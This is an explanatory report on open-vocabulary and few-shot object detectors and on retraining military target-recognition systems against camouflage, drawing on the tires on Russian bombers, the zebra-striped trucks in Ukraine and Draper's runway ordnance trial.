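# Open-vocabulary and few-shot vision models and the retraining of military perception systems

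## How detectors recognize objects and what retraining involves

An object detector takes in an image and returns a set of boxes around the objects it finds, each with a label such as "truck" and a confidence score. Armed forces run detectors on drone video, satellite images and vehicle sights, mainly because their sensors record far more than analysts can look through. Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, recounts in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that Project Maven, the best-known American program of this kind, started in 2017 because drones were producing video faster than people could process it. Maven used deep learning to pick out the vehicles and equipment in that video.

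Detectors learn from labeled pictures. An adversary can exploit this by repainting a truck, draping a cover over a launcher or putting up a plywood tank, so that the training pictures no longer match what the camera records. The usual remedy is retraining, which updates the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) on new data. Two newer kinds of model might reduce how often retraining is needed or how much work it takes. Open-vocabulary detectors find whatever object types an operator names in text when the model runs. Few-shot methods adapt a model to a new type with a handful of labeled images, typically one to thirty.

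### Closed-set detectors and the retraining cycle

A closed-set detector finds and labels only the object types that its developers chose when they trained it. Its last stage has one output per type. For each candidate region, the model computes a score for each type, such as "tank" or "truck", and reports the highest-scoring type if its score passes a threshold. An object of any other type has no matching output, so the detector either ignores it or gives it a wrong label. To add a type, developers have to add an output and train the model again.

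For a stable list of targets, this is still a good design. Roboflow (2026), a company that sells tools for building vision systems, advises that a specialized detector fine-tuned (retrained from an already trained model) on a few hundred to a few thousand labeled images is almost always the most accurate and cheapest choice. Roboflow benefits when customers train models, but it also recommends text-prompted detectors to customers whose categories change often. Facing an adversary that can change the appearance of targets with paint is a fairly extreme case of that problem.

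Retraining begins when somebody notices that the model has stopped working on some images. This is hard because a missed vehicle leaves no trace in the output. An analyst has to find it another way, such as by checking the same images by hand or comparing them with data from another sensor.

Developers then need pictures of the changed target. According to Pierson, US classification rules routinely keep developers from the data they need when adversaries adapt, and the relevant images are scattered across agencies and secrecy levels. Simulation can partly make up for the shortage. Breaking Defense reported that the arms maker BAE Systems generates synthetic images to train the target recognition model for the Army's Bradley fighting vehicles. However, developers can only simulate a disguise that somebody has already seen or guessed.

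Next, people label the images by drawing a box around each object and naming it. Targeting needs finer labels than general analysis does. In Pierson's example, an analyst can often work with "tank", while someone choosing targets has to tell a T-72 from a T-90, and the finer labels go out of date as crews modify their vehicles. The image set must also include negative examples, which show things that look like the target but are something else.

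The training run itself can be fairly short. According to ExecutiveGov, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, commander of the US Army's 4th Infantry Division, told reporters that soldiers had spent a week training models to recognize old vehicle hulks on a firing range as tanks. The range was the Army's own, and nobody was trying to hide the hulks.

Testers then run the new model on images it has not trained on. These should include the old targets as well as the new one, because an update can make the model worse at recognizing the old ones. Pierson writes that outputs used for targeting have to stay reliable across sensors, conditions and time. The last step is deployment, where Pierson blames acquisition rules for treating a model as finished software, so that each approval freezes it.

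Much of the delay in retraining is organizational, as the US Navy has shown. At an exercise in fall 2023, it cut the time needed to update target recognition on underwater drones from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) covers the award under which the work continued. US Central Command has since bought a system that lets units train and deploy vision models without data scientists, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. military adopts Raft system for battlefield computer vision tasks*. Even with a faster pipeline, someone must still collect and label images of the changed target, and open-vocabulary and few-shot models might shorten or remove those steps.

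### How testers score a detector

Testers compare the predicted boxes with boxes that people drew. They usually measure the fit by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A prediction counts as correct if its label is right and its IoU exceeds a set threshold, often 0.5.

Suppose a set of images contains 100 trucks and a detector reports 80 boxes, 60 of them correct. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, 60/80 or 0.75. Recall is the share of real objects found, 60/100 or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67. Lowering the confidence threshold makes the detector report more boxes, which usually raises recall and lowers precision.

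Average precision (AP) removes the choice of threshold by averaging precision over recall levels. Papers usually compute it for each object type and then average across types. AP runs from 0 to 1, though papers usually report it on a scale of 0 to 100. *FocusOVD* (2026) follows a common convention in which plain AP also averages over IoU requirements from 0.50 to 0.95, while AP50 and AP75 fix the requirement at 0.50 and 0.75, respectively. The two standard test sets for general detectors are COCO, with 80 everyday object types, and LVIS, with 1,203 types that range from frequent to rare.

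### Matching image regions to words

An open-vocabulary detector draws boxes around objects, as a conventional detector does, but it has no fixed list of classes. *SL-Ground* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines it as a detector that takes an image and a set of class descriptions from the user, and returns boxes, labels drawn from that set, and scores. The user can extend the set at any time without retraining the model.

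Two encoders make this possible. An encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, the embedding. One encoder handles images and the other text, and their joint training pulls the embedding of a picture toward the embedding of a phrase that describes it. At run time the detector proposes regions that may contain an object, computes an embedding for each region and each prompt, and measures how closely the two point in the same direction. That measure is the cosine similarity,

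cos(r, t) = (r · t) / (‖r‖ ‖t‖),

where r is the region's embedding and t the prompt's. For embeddings of length 1 it reduces to the dot product: multiply the numbers pairwise and add up the results. The detector reports every match above a threshold. Fu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *WeDetect*, compare the process to a search engine, with the prompt as the query and the image regions as the documents.

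An invented example shows the effect of a coat of paint. Each embedding in it has three numbers, the third of which represents stripes, and the threshold is 0.5. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and no single number represents a feature as simple as stripes.

| Image region | Prompt "truck" (1, 0, 0) | Prompt "striped truck" (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Truck in original paint (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.80 | 0.48 |
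| Same truck, repainted (0.4, 0.3, 0.87) | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| Striped awning (0, 0.3, 0.95) | 0.00 | 0.76 |

The truck in its original paint matches "truck" at 0.8, and the detector reports it. The new paint halves the first two numbers and adds a large third one, so the score falls to 0.4 and the detector no longer reports the truck. If an operator types "striped truck", the score rises to 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.87 × 0.8, or about 0.94, and the detector reports the truck again, with no new images and no training. The truck in its original paint scores only 0.48 on the new prompt, so the operator has to keep both prompts running. The new prompt also gives stripes so much weight that the detector reports an awning.

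In practice the scores are less transparent. Li and colleagues' detector, for example, divides the dot product by the square root of the embedding's length and adds a learned correction. Thresholds are also a matter of choice. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026), a comparison of five detectors, uses thresholds of 0.35 for the box and 0.25 for the match with the text.

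Changing the prompt can help a detector recognize an object only if the detector proposes a region containing it. If paint breaks up a truck's outline so thoroughly that no box forms around it, there is no embedding to compare with the prompt, and rewording the prompt won't help. In some designs this is less of a problem because the prompt also influences which regions are proposed. Li and colleagues' model keeps the image positions that score highest against any of the named classes, so a better description can also produce a box where there would otherwise be none.

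The other condition is that the encoders represent the difference. If the text encoder had placed "striped truck" almost on top of "truck", near (1, 0, 0), the new prompt would also have scored about 0.4. This weakness occurs in real detectors. Li and colleagues gave three detectors of one family the names of 189 car models, with no training on those cars. The detectors scored between 0.1 and 0.9 AP on the 100-point scale, although they scored 45.6 to 48.8 on COCO. These were small models trained on a modest amount of data. After fine-tuning, the best of them reached 86.0, so the images had captured the differences, but the original embeddings had not made use of them.

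Visual attributes such as color and pattern are more relevant to the striped truck. Li and colleagues also list results on FG-OVD, a benchmark that tests whether a detector can pick the right description of an object over wrong ones. Grounding DINO, a widely used open-vocabulary detector, scored 62.5 AP when the wrong descriptions were obviously different from the right one and 17.0 when they were hard to tell from it. It scored 31.0 on patterns. An operator who types "striped truck" is therefore relying on one of the encoder's less reliable capabilities.

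Embeddings also drift for reasons unrelated to an adversary. *ODOV*, by Zhang, Han and colleagues, distinguishes changes in object types from changes in how images look, and notes that the two often occur together. It tested an open-vocabulary detector that scored 26.5 AP on ordinary photographs. Degrading the images lowered AP to 20.7 under the heavier of two haze settings and to 12.3 under the heavier noise setting. Repainting a truck likewise changes how it looks, and the ability to name new object types was not designed to handle such changes.

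### From CLIP to SAM 3 and its successors

The shared space for images and text goes back to CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021 after training it on hundreds of millions of captioned images. CLIP matched text to whole images. Google's OWL-ViT (2022) extended this to regions by encoding each prompt separately and comparing it with patches of the image. Grounding DINO, released in 2023 by the Chinese institute IDEA Research, mixes text and image features at several layers before producing detections. This improves accuracy but slows detection, because the image features then depend on the prompt. Fu and colleagues calculate that Grounding DINO needs 31 separate runs per image to cover all 1,203 LVIS object types, 40 at a time.

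YOLO-World, which Tencent released in 2024, was designed for speed. It computes the text embeddings in advance and merges them into the detector's weights. This let it process 52 images a second in Tsourveloudis's comparison, against about 3 for Grounding DINO, a difference that matters on a drone. A new prompt requires exporting the model again, but not retraining it. *YOLOE-26* (2026) continues this line of fast detectors and accepts text prompts, image prompts or no prompt.

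*VL-SAM-v3* (Liu, Lin and Wang, 2026) compares most of the models in this lineage on LVIS. All scores below are zero-shot, meaning the models were not trained on any examples from the collection the test set comes from. The models differ in size and training data, so the table shows the field's progress better than the merit of any one design.

| Model | Year | AP, all types | AP, rare types |
|---|---|---|---|
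| Grounding DINO (large) | 2023 | 33.9 | 22.2 |
| OWL-ST (large), the training recipe behind OWLv2 | 2023 | 40.9 | 41.5 |
| YOLO-World (large) | 2024 | 35.4 | 27.6 |
| LLMDet (large) | 2025 | 51.1 | 45.1 |
| SAM 3 | 2025 | 59.1 | 61.9 |
| SAM 3 with VL-SAM-v3's visual memory | 2026 | 60.2 | 63.4 |

The column for rare types is more relevant here because a disguised launcher is a rare object. Grounding DINO, YOLO-World and LLMDet all scored clearly lower on rare types than on the full set. OWL-ST and SAM 3 scored slightly higher on rare types.

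Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (*SAM 3*, 2025) trained Meta's SAM 3 model on images with 4 million distinct phrases, including many "hard negatives", which are plausible phrases for things absent from the picture. One component of the model estimates the probability that the named object is anywhere in the image, and the others score its possible locations on the assumption that it is present. Each candidate's final score is the product of the two numbers. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) attributes this split to a conflict between recognition, which benefits from the whole scene, and localization, which is local.

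Carion and colleagues also argue that AP overstates how well detectors work in practice. A user has to fix a confidence threshold in advance, and AP does not show whether any fixed threshold will work. Their metric, cgF1, discards every prediction below 0.5 confidence. It then multiplies an F1 score for how well the model locates objects that are present by a correlation coefficient for how well it judges whether they are present. On COCO, the older LLMDet nearly matches SAM 3, at 55.6 AP against 56.4. On Meta's benchmark of unusual phrases and hard negatives, LLMDet gets a cgF1 of 6.8 and SAM 3 gets 55.7, while humans get 74.0. Part of that gap reflects the benchmark's much wider vocabulary, and Meta designed both the benchmark and SAM 3. Still, most frames from a military sensor contain no target, so a detector that cannot recognize when a target is absent would overwhelm its operators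 with false alarms.

Work since then has mostly extended SAM 3. Meta released SAM 3.1 on March 27, 2026, with faster tracking of many objects at once. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (Wu, Liu and Zhen, 2026) describes an add-on trained to handle prompts such as "transparent object", which the original model handles badly because it was designed for the names of things. Among fast detectors, *RT-DETR-World* (2026) reports 40.0 AP on LVIS, above YOLO-World's score and far below SAM 3's.

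General-purpose vision-language models (VLMs), which handle images and text together, can now also draw boxes around objects. As of November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra led Roboflow's benchmark at 84.7 AP50, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.5. Among models within 15 points of the leader, the fastest averaged nine seconds per request. That might be fast enough for an analyst reviewing satellite images, but hardly for a drone in flight.

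### Prompts, exemplars and new weights

An operator whose detector has lost a target can respond in three ways: edit the prompt, supply exemplars, or have the weights updated.

Editing the prompt takes minutes and requires no images, but it works only if someone can put the change into words and the encoders represent those words. Those conditions are hard to meet for an improvised cover that has no name. Liu and colleagues similarly criticize text prompts in general for specifying what to find but giving few clues about how it will look.

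An exemplar is an example image used as a prompt, without changing the model's weights. In SAM 3, the user draws a box around one object, a separate encoder turns it into an embedding, and the model searches for similar objects. In a test limited to LVIS images that contained the object, AP was 54.7 with text alone, 76.0 with one exemplar, and 78.4 with both. *LV-OSD* (2026) also found that combining the two kinds of prompt worked better than using either alone. Carion and colleagues simulated a user who marks missed objects and false alarms. After three marks, cgF1 was 21.6 points higher than with text alone, and it stopped improving after the fourth.

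SAM 3's exemplar came from the same image that the model was searching, so the light, camera and angle were the same. A photograph of a disguised truck taken from the ground last week is a much weaker clue to what a drone will record today. VL-SAM-v3 uses examples from other images. It stores embeddings from labeled pictures, retrieves the twelve closest to each prompt and uses their weighted average to mark where the object is likely to be in the new image. With SAM 3 as the base detector, this added 1.1 points of AP on LVIS, and 1.5 on rare types. The stored pictures were general photographs, so the result does not show how much a few well-chosen pictures of one new target would add.

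Updating the weights is the slowest response, but it can change the most, because it can teach the encoder a difference it did not represent before. It requires the labeling and testing steps of the retraining cycle again, though on a smaller scale when a few images are enough. It can also make the detector less accurate on other data. The detector that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on car models fell from 48.8 to 30.5 AP on COCO.

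The distinction between these responses is less clear for a testing office than for an engineer. A new prompt or exemplar leaves the approved weights unchanged, but it changes what the system reports, as the striped awning did, so a careful tester would want to rerun at least some of the trials.

### Camouflage, decoys and adversarial patches

The adversary's measures differ in the error they are meant to cause. Camouflage is meant to cause a miss, by matching a real target to its background or breaking up its shape. It was invented to fool people and generally works on both people and machines. It can act at either stage of a detector, by preventing a region proposal or by moving the region's embedding away from the prompt.

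A decoy is a false target built or painted to be mistaken for a real one and so cause a false alarm. A good decoy has an embedding close to that of the real vehicle, and neither a better prompt nor an exemplar helps much when the two look alike to the sensor. Broader prompts can make the problem worse because they match more decoys as well as more disguised vehicles.

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that an attacker optimizes by computer to make a model miss an object or misjudge its location. The patch is usually conspicuous to people, such as a bright square on a vehicle in plain view. The attacker adjusts the pattern step by step according to how a model responds. Unlike camouflaging a vehicle with paint and netting, this requires access to the target model (a white-box attack) or to another model that errs in similar ways (a transfer attack).

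## Tires on bombers and striped trucks in the war in Ukraine

In late August 2023, a satellite photographed a Russian Tu-95 bomber with tires laid across its wings and fuselage. The bomber was at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from Ukraine that Ukrainian long-range drones had attacked many times. Tires also appeared on Tu-160 bombers there, and later on smaller aircraft such as the Su-34. Some observers thought the tires were makeshift armor. The War Zone, a defense news site, argued instead that Russia wanted to confuse missiles that find their targets by matching images, and made the case again in *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024).

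A missile of this kind carries a library of pictures. Near the end of its flight, its seeker compares the scene ahead with the library and steers toward the match. The seeker transmits nothing, so it is hard to detect, and radio jamming does not affect it. Ukraine had recently received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG cruise missiles, whose seekers form infrared images, and had begun to use a version of its own Neptune missile that reportedly works in a similar way. The timing fits the explanation, as do the bomber silhouettes that Russia painted on the tarmac at Engels-2, but all of this evidence is circumstantial. An image-matching seeker compares pictures directly, unlike a trained detector, but both can fail when an object no longer resembles the pictures prepared beforehand.

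On September 13, 2024, Schuyler Moore discussed the tires while speaking about computer vision at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington. Moore was then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which directs American operations in the Middle East. In the transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), Moore gives the example of a model for detecting planes from above and says that many computer vision models have difficulty recognizing a plane once somebody puts tires on its wings.

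The War Zone reported Moore's remark as official confirmation of Russia's motive, but in the passage about tires he mentioned neither Russia nor any missile, and he gave no model names or error rates. The remark is decent evidence that tires cause trouble for detectors but only weak evidence of why Russian crews put them on bombers.

### The cost of a six-month update

Moore complained mainly about the distance between the people who build models and the people who use them. Developers might update a model twice a year, and between updates its users had no way to tell them that the enemy had started covering things with tarps or driving different vehicles. If a fix for the tires takes six months, the adversary can respond the next day: "you didn't like tires? OK, I'll put something else on top." The command would then have spent a lot of time on computer vision and gained very little.

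To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose users need two days to notice that a new cover has broken the model. The model is out of date for those two days and until the fix is ready, then current until the adversary changes the cover again. The table shows the share of time the model is current under three fixes. The first takes Moore's six months, the second takes three days (roughly the speed the US Navy reached with its underwater drones), and the third is a new text prompt that takes effect at once.

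| Fix | Cover changes every week | Every two months | Every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month retraining | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Three-day retraining | 29% | 92% | 99% |
| New prompt | 71% | 97% | 99% |

A prompt is far better than fast retraining if the cover changes every week. If it changes every two months, the difference is only five points, and most of the remaining loss comes from the time it takes to notice the problem, which prompting doesn't shorten. The calculation assumes that every fix works completely but doesn't help against the next cover. The second assumption puts retraining at a disadvantage, because a detector trained on wings under tires, tarps and netting may learn to give less weight to whatever is lying on a wing, so a fourth cover may reduce its accuracy less than the first did.

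Much depends on how often adversaries change the appearance of their equipment, and there is little public evidence on this. Gregory Allen, who chaired the discussion at CSIS, cited his colleague Kate Bondar, who studies the war, for the view that Russian tactics change every week and that models have to change as quickly. Allen contrasted this with self-driving cars, for which stop signs will still be red next week. But as Allen relayed it, Bondar's point was about tactics in general, not the appearance of vehicles. The use of tires changed slowly, spreading to more types of aircraft over the following months. The overnight switch to another cover was Moore's hypothetical.

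Moore wanted users to label new data themselves and have the model retrained on it. A user who noticed the tires could start labeling at once, perhaps marking a different plane shape or a change of color on top of the wings. The command was looking at "low-code" and "no-code" tools for this, which people can operate with little or no programming. About 100 vendors entered a competition to supply one. The command chose five and planned to give their models to five groups of its own users the following month. The vendors could not talk to the users during the trial, because Moore wanted to know whether somebody at a forward base could use the tools without an engineer. The users would grade the tools on usability, which mattered more to the command in this trial than accuracy.

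Moore called the idea a hypothesis that might be wrong. Central Command later bought a system that lets units train vision models without data scientists, which suggests that the command still believed in it. At the same event as Moore, Alex Miller, chief technology officer to the Army's chief of staff, gave another reason to let units train their own models. He said the Army does not have enough technical staff to support every use, and in a large war it could not post a contractor's engineer to every unit. Moore did not want quick retraining for everything. For threats that look the same over long periods, Moore praised the models that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency supplies through Maven.

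### Labels that users can make and labels that targeting needs

Moore's remedy depends on labels made by users in the field being good enough to train on. But Pierson, writing in 2026 from experience at that agency, says that imagery for intelligence production must meet standards of provenance, consistency and reliability, and that analysts do not create labels casually. The standards are most demanding for targeting, which uses finer labels that need constant updating as crews modify their vehicles.

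Classification rules also slow the fix, since a user with the right clearance may have an excellent picture of the new cover but be unable to send it to the developers. Pierson recommends that officials expect computer vision to keep changing when they approve it, and write retraining and performance monitoring into the authorization.

Pierson also argues that foundation models, which developers train on very broad data before adapting them to particular tasks, have already reduced the need for large sets of custom labels. This is a general claim that no military test supports. Open-vocabulary models do have a particular advantage here, because a cleared user who can type a description or supply an example image on the spot doesn't have to send secret images to a developer. Testers would still need images of the changed target to check whether the new prompt works, so secrecy rules would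 still delay the evaluation.

### Zebra stripes on the supply roads

The second episode began in late May 2026, when photographs of oddly painted Russian trucks appeared on social media. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, identified them as Ural and KamAZ heavy trucks painted in at least two patterns, one of fairly straight zebra stripes and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes. The white paint covered most of the outside, including the wheels and tires.

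Ukraine was then attacking Russian supply lines with medium-range drones, up to 200 kilometers behind the front. According to the broadcaster RFE/RL, these included the Hornet, a polystyrene attack drone that reportedly costs $6,000. Its operator reportedly selects an object, which AI may have flagged, and the drone then dives at it without further steering. One person might supervise several drones this way. The campaign was disrupting Russian supplies. Charter 97's *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color* (2026) reports restrictions on freight traffic from May 21 on the highway linking Russia to Crimea, and cites a count of more than 60 trucks burned on two other roads in three weeks.

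The paint resembles the "dazzle" schemes that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for ships in 1917. Those were meant to mislead a submarine crew about a ship's course and speed so that its torpedoes would miss. Disguising a truck's speed would do little against a drone that can follow it, so the paint would have to prevent the drone's software from recognizing a truck at all.

Whether the stripes can confuse a drone depends on the stage of the attack. A Russian blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a repost of a France 24 article, thought they were meant to disrupt the Hornet's guidance in its final approach. Newdick thinks they are more likely meant to disrupt the earlier search for targets, which makes better sense. During the search, a detector has to detect a truck on a patch of road. In the final approach,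 the drone only has to track an object the operator has already chosen, and bold stripes, if anything, make that easier.

RFE/RL suggested that the swirling pattern might have evolved from the zebra stripes. However, Newdick had recorded both patterns by June 1, within days of the first photographs, so two units could equally have painted them independently, starting at about the same time. The trucks are therefore not much better evidence of weekly adaptation than the tires, though they do show how quickly an army can change the look of its vehicles with a little white paint.

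### What experts expected of the paint

Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, explained to RFE/RL how the stripes could work. A detector learns from labeled pictures to associate colors, patterns, textures and gradients with a label. For Russian vehicles, forest green and the painted letter "Z" are obvious features to learn. De Cubber said stripes will certainly affect the detector's performance if its training data contains no striped trucks, but he did not estimate by how much.

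Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint moves a truck "out of distribution", outside the range of images on which the model trained. People easily see through the disguise, but the model would need retraining on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, and Russia could then change the pattern, forcing another round of retraining. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), a notice from Humphreys's group, the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, describes the underlying weakness as "brittleness", the dependence of many models on a few very specific features.

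Newer models most directly cast doubt on this account's figure of thousands of images, since few-shot methods might need only a handful and a new prompt might need none. Developers also don't have to wait for Russia's next design. Newdick points out that they can train models quickly in a digital environment, where they could paint a simulated truck in any number of patterns, although it is unclear how hard it would be to cover an unlimited variety.

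The stripes could also help the attacker. Newdick observes that developers could train a drone to look for the pattern itself, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like it and only Russian trucks have it. According to Modern Ghana, Branka Marijan, a researcher at Project Ploughshares in Canada, warned that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Even without retraining, a prompt that gives stripes a lot of weight carries the same risk, as the striped awning showed earlier.

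The stripes may not matter to thermal cameras, which register heat from the truck's engine and body. Marijan expected the paint to offer very little protection against a drone that relies mainly on such cameras. Newdick likewise thinks that infrared sensors may have no trouble with the stripes, especially at longer wavelengths. But Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, thinks the outcome depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, on how the drone combines its cameras, and on whether the paint reduces the truck's heat signature or comes with thermal camouflage. If the paint does not change the thermal image, a detector trained on thermal images needs neither retraining nor a new prompt. Tires on a bomber's wing, however, probably change its thermal image as well as its visible one.

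Even paint that works only briefly might be worthwhile. Marijan described it as a quick and cheap measure that suits a war of attrition, in which each side tries to waste the other's resources and force it to adapt. By that standard, the cost of repainting some trucks should be compared with Ukraine's cost of collecting and labeling new data and testing the model. A model that needs only a new line of text would lower Ukraine's cost.

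### Military buses and school buses

De Cubber also told RFE/RL that the list of objects a targeting system looks for has to stay tightly constrained, because a detector trained on military buses should not generalize to school buses. This is awkward for open-vocabulary detectors, whose main strength is recognizing objects well outside any such list.

Training a detector on many paint patterns pushes it to ignore paint and rely on shape, which can help it recognize repainted trucks. But paint and markings are a large part of what distinguishes an army truck from a civilian one. Ural and KamAZ also sell trucks to civilians, and Ukraine's drones look for targets on roads that civilians use. A detector that has learned to ignore paint has therefore lost some of its ability to tell army trucks from civilian ones.

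In a hypothetical example, 100 military and 900 civilian trucks use a road, and Russia has repainted some of the military ones. One detector requires green paint and military markings. It finds 60 of the military trucks and wrongly flags 9 civilian ones, so its recall is 0.60 and its precision is 60/69, or 0.87. A second detector ignores paint. It finds 95 military trucks but also flags 180 civilian ones, so its recall is 0.95 and its precision is 95/275, or 0.35. Nearly two out of three of its alarms are civilian trucks, but it would look like a clear success in a test that used only pictures of repainted military trucks.

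An operator can try to narrow the search again by typing "military truck". How well this works depends on how well the encoders distinguish military trucks from civilian ones, and Grounding DINO's low score on closely similar descriptions suggests that they may not do it well. "Military" also describes who owns and uses a vehicle, which a model can only infer from visible signs. Zebra stripes are easier to prompt for because they are simple to describe and civilian trucks do not currently have them. This advantage lasts only as long as Russia picks patterns that civilians do not use.

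Human oversight reduces the danger but does not remove it. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's program for military technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorizes a strike. If so, a false alarm only takes up the operator's attention, at least at first. The problem grows if one operator supervises several drones and most of their alarms are wrong. Moore insisted that users must check a model's output at every step. Miller warned that users who get one really bad answer from a system may never trust it again.

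### Evidence on whether the paint works

People on both sides of the war have dismissed the stripes. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, promised in UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026) to hit "zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as". He gave no data and had every reason to sound confident. Pro-Russian bloggers' doubts deserve a little more weight because the bloggers are questioning their own side's tactic. One of them, Kirill Fedorov, said the paint is useless if a person is flying the drone. The stripes make a truck more conspicuous to people, and according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, remote operators were still flying the drones in July 2026.

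Strike counts do not show whether the paint works either. Euromaidan Press' *Russia bet 50 vehicles that the drones would miss* cites the mapper Clément Molin, who counted 600 Russian cargo trucks destroyed or damaged in official videos from June, or 20 a day, and another 240 from the first week of July, or 34 a day. The paint did not stop the campaign, but Molin's totals do not separate striped trucks from plain ones. Measuring the paint's effect would also require knowing how many trucks of each kind were on the roads and whether software or a person first spotted each one. Videos of successful strikes also leave out the trucks that drones flew past without noticing, which are the cases where the paint would have worked.

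Just as little is public about the software. *Ukraine’s “Hornet” Drone Is Now Hunting Russian Trucks on Its Own* (Khomenko) bases its account of the Hornet's targeting on April footage of a drone hitting trucks, reportedly without manual correction at the end. Viewers cannot tell from such footage whether the drone carries a closed-set detector, an open-vocabulary one or only a tracker that follows whatever the operator selects. The drone's origin is also unclear. Khomenko connects the name with Ukrainian volunteer groups such as Wild Hornets, whereas RFE/RL calls the drone American-made. Brave1 confirmed that Ukraine keeps adapting to new camouflage but declined to give specifics.

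No published test of an open-vocabulary detector on the striped trucks is known. The closest is an informal trial by the pro-Russian Telegram channel Two Majors, which Charter 97 reported on June 1. The channel said that Perplexity, Gemini and Grok easily identified the truck and also detected that it was camouflaged. It dismissed the paint as ineffective.

This is to be expected of models trained on a large share of the internet's pictures, which include many trucks and stripes. It is some evidence that a broadly trained model can handle paint that experts expected to defeat a narrowly trained one. But the channel did not describe its method, and the photographs of striped trucks in circulation were mostly clear close-ups. In a drone's video, a truck may be a few dozen pixels long and partly hidden by dust or trees. Showing a chatbot one photograph of a truck also doesn't test whether it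 would raise false alarms over other vehicles, such as buses. And these chatbots run on large remote computers, while a $6,000 drone is limited to a model that fits on board or a radio link that the enemy is trying to jam.

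## Draper's target recognizer, which takes its targets from text

Draper, a nonprofit research laboratory in Massachusetts that develops technology for the US government, has tested an open-vocabulary detector in a military trial and published the scores. The targets were unexploded bombs and shells on a runway, but the system is meant to solve the problem Moore described with the tires, because its user can redefine a target in words on the spot. *An Application-Agnostic Automatic Target Recognition System Using Vision Language Models* (Palladino, Gajewski and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and the trial.

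The recognizer's developers claim that people without technical training can add a target type just before a run, using text, example images or both, with no retraining. They say that adding a type to a conventional network can take days or weeks of training, even on a large computing cluster. In their example photograph of Army trucks, the system marks the two medic trucks but not others that look almost the same. Recognizing a repainted vehicle would require similar distinctions, but one photograph doesn't show how reliably the system can make them.

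### From a description to a map of detections

The user starts by describing each target's visible features, which Draper's own team did for the trial. The team described the 155 mm artillery shell as "shaped like a bullet" and olive to brown with yellow markings. They described the BLU-97, a small bomb that a larger one scatters, as resembling an elongated beer can with a cloth napkin at one end. The team also prepared exemplars, some with added noise to make them look more like drone footage.

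An existing model, MM-OVOD, then searches each video frame. Its first stage proposes boxes without using the text, and its second stage scores each box against every definition. MM-OVOD was among the best open-vocabulary detectors when Draper began work in early 2024, with an AP of 27.3 on the rare types in LVIS. SAM 3 has since reached 61.9, although the two scores are not strictly comparable because MM-OVOD's is based on the overlap of outlines and SAM 3's on the overlap of boxes. Draper designed the system so that a newer model can replace MM-OVOD.

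Next, the system links detections of the same object across frames. For a box in one frame and a box in the next, it computes a match quality,

q = (v₁ · v₂) / d,

where v₁ and v₂ are the boxes' lists of type scores and d is the distance between their centers. Two boxes match well if they are close together and have similar scores. The method that Draper adapted used IoU in place of distance, but the drone flew so fast for its frame rate that boxes around the same object often did not overlap at all.

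The system then averages the scores for each type along each chain of linked boxes. Suppose a bomb scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7 as type A in three frames, and 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 as type B. The second frame alone would give the label B, but the averages are 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, so the whole chain is labeled A. Averaging improved results slightly in the trial. Bridging gaps between chains did not help. Deleting short chains removed some false alarms but also some real bombs, so Draper left that step out.

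Finally, the system stitches the frames into one picture of the runway and adds a spot for each detection, brighter for more confident detections. A drone that flies back and forth films the same patch of ground several times, so a real bomb should build up a brighter spot than a one-off error. The published scores do not include this step.

### The runway trial at Eglin

The trial was part of a contest to find software that could help clear unexploded ordnance from airfields. The contest rules in the Office of Naval Research's *Automated Target Recognition for Rapid Area Detection* (2024) set the algorithm test for a week in March 2024. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, the organizers scattered ordnance on an airstrip in different layouts, and drones filmed it in color from 8 to 10 meters up. Palladino and colleagues report results for 21 layouts with 410 objects of six types, at a confidence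 threshold of 0.1.

| Type | Objects | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 155 mm shell | 36 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| BLU-26 | 100 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| BLU-63 | 19 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| BLU-97 | 59 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| PTAB-2.5KO | 95 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Rockeye | 101 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Weighted by number of objects | 410 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Macro average, as published | 410 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

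The system gave the right label to about 277 of the 410 objects. It did best on the two round bombs, BLU-26 and BLU-63. Its precision was poor for the BLU-97, a label it applied about 83 times and got wrong about 48 times.

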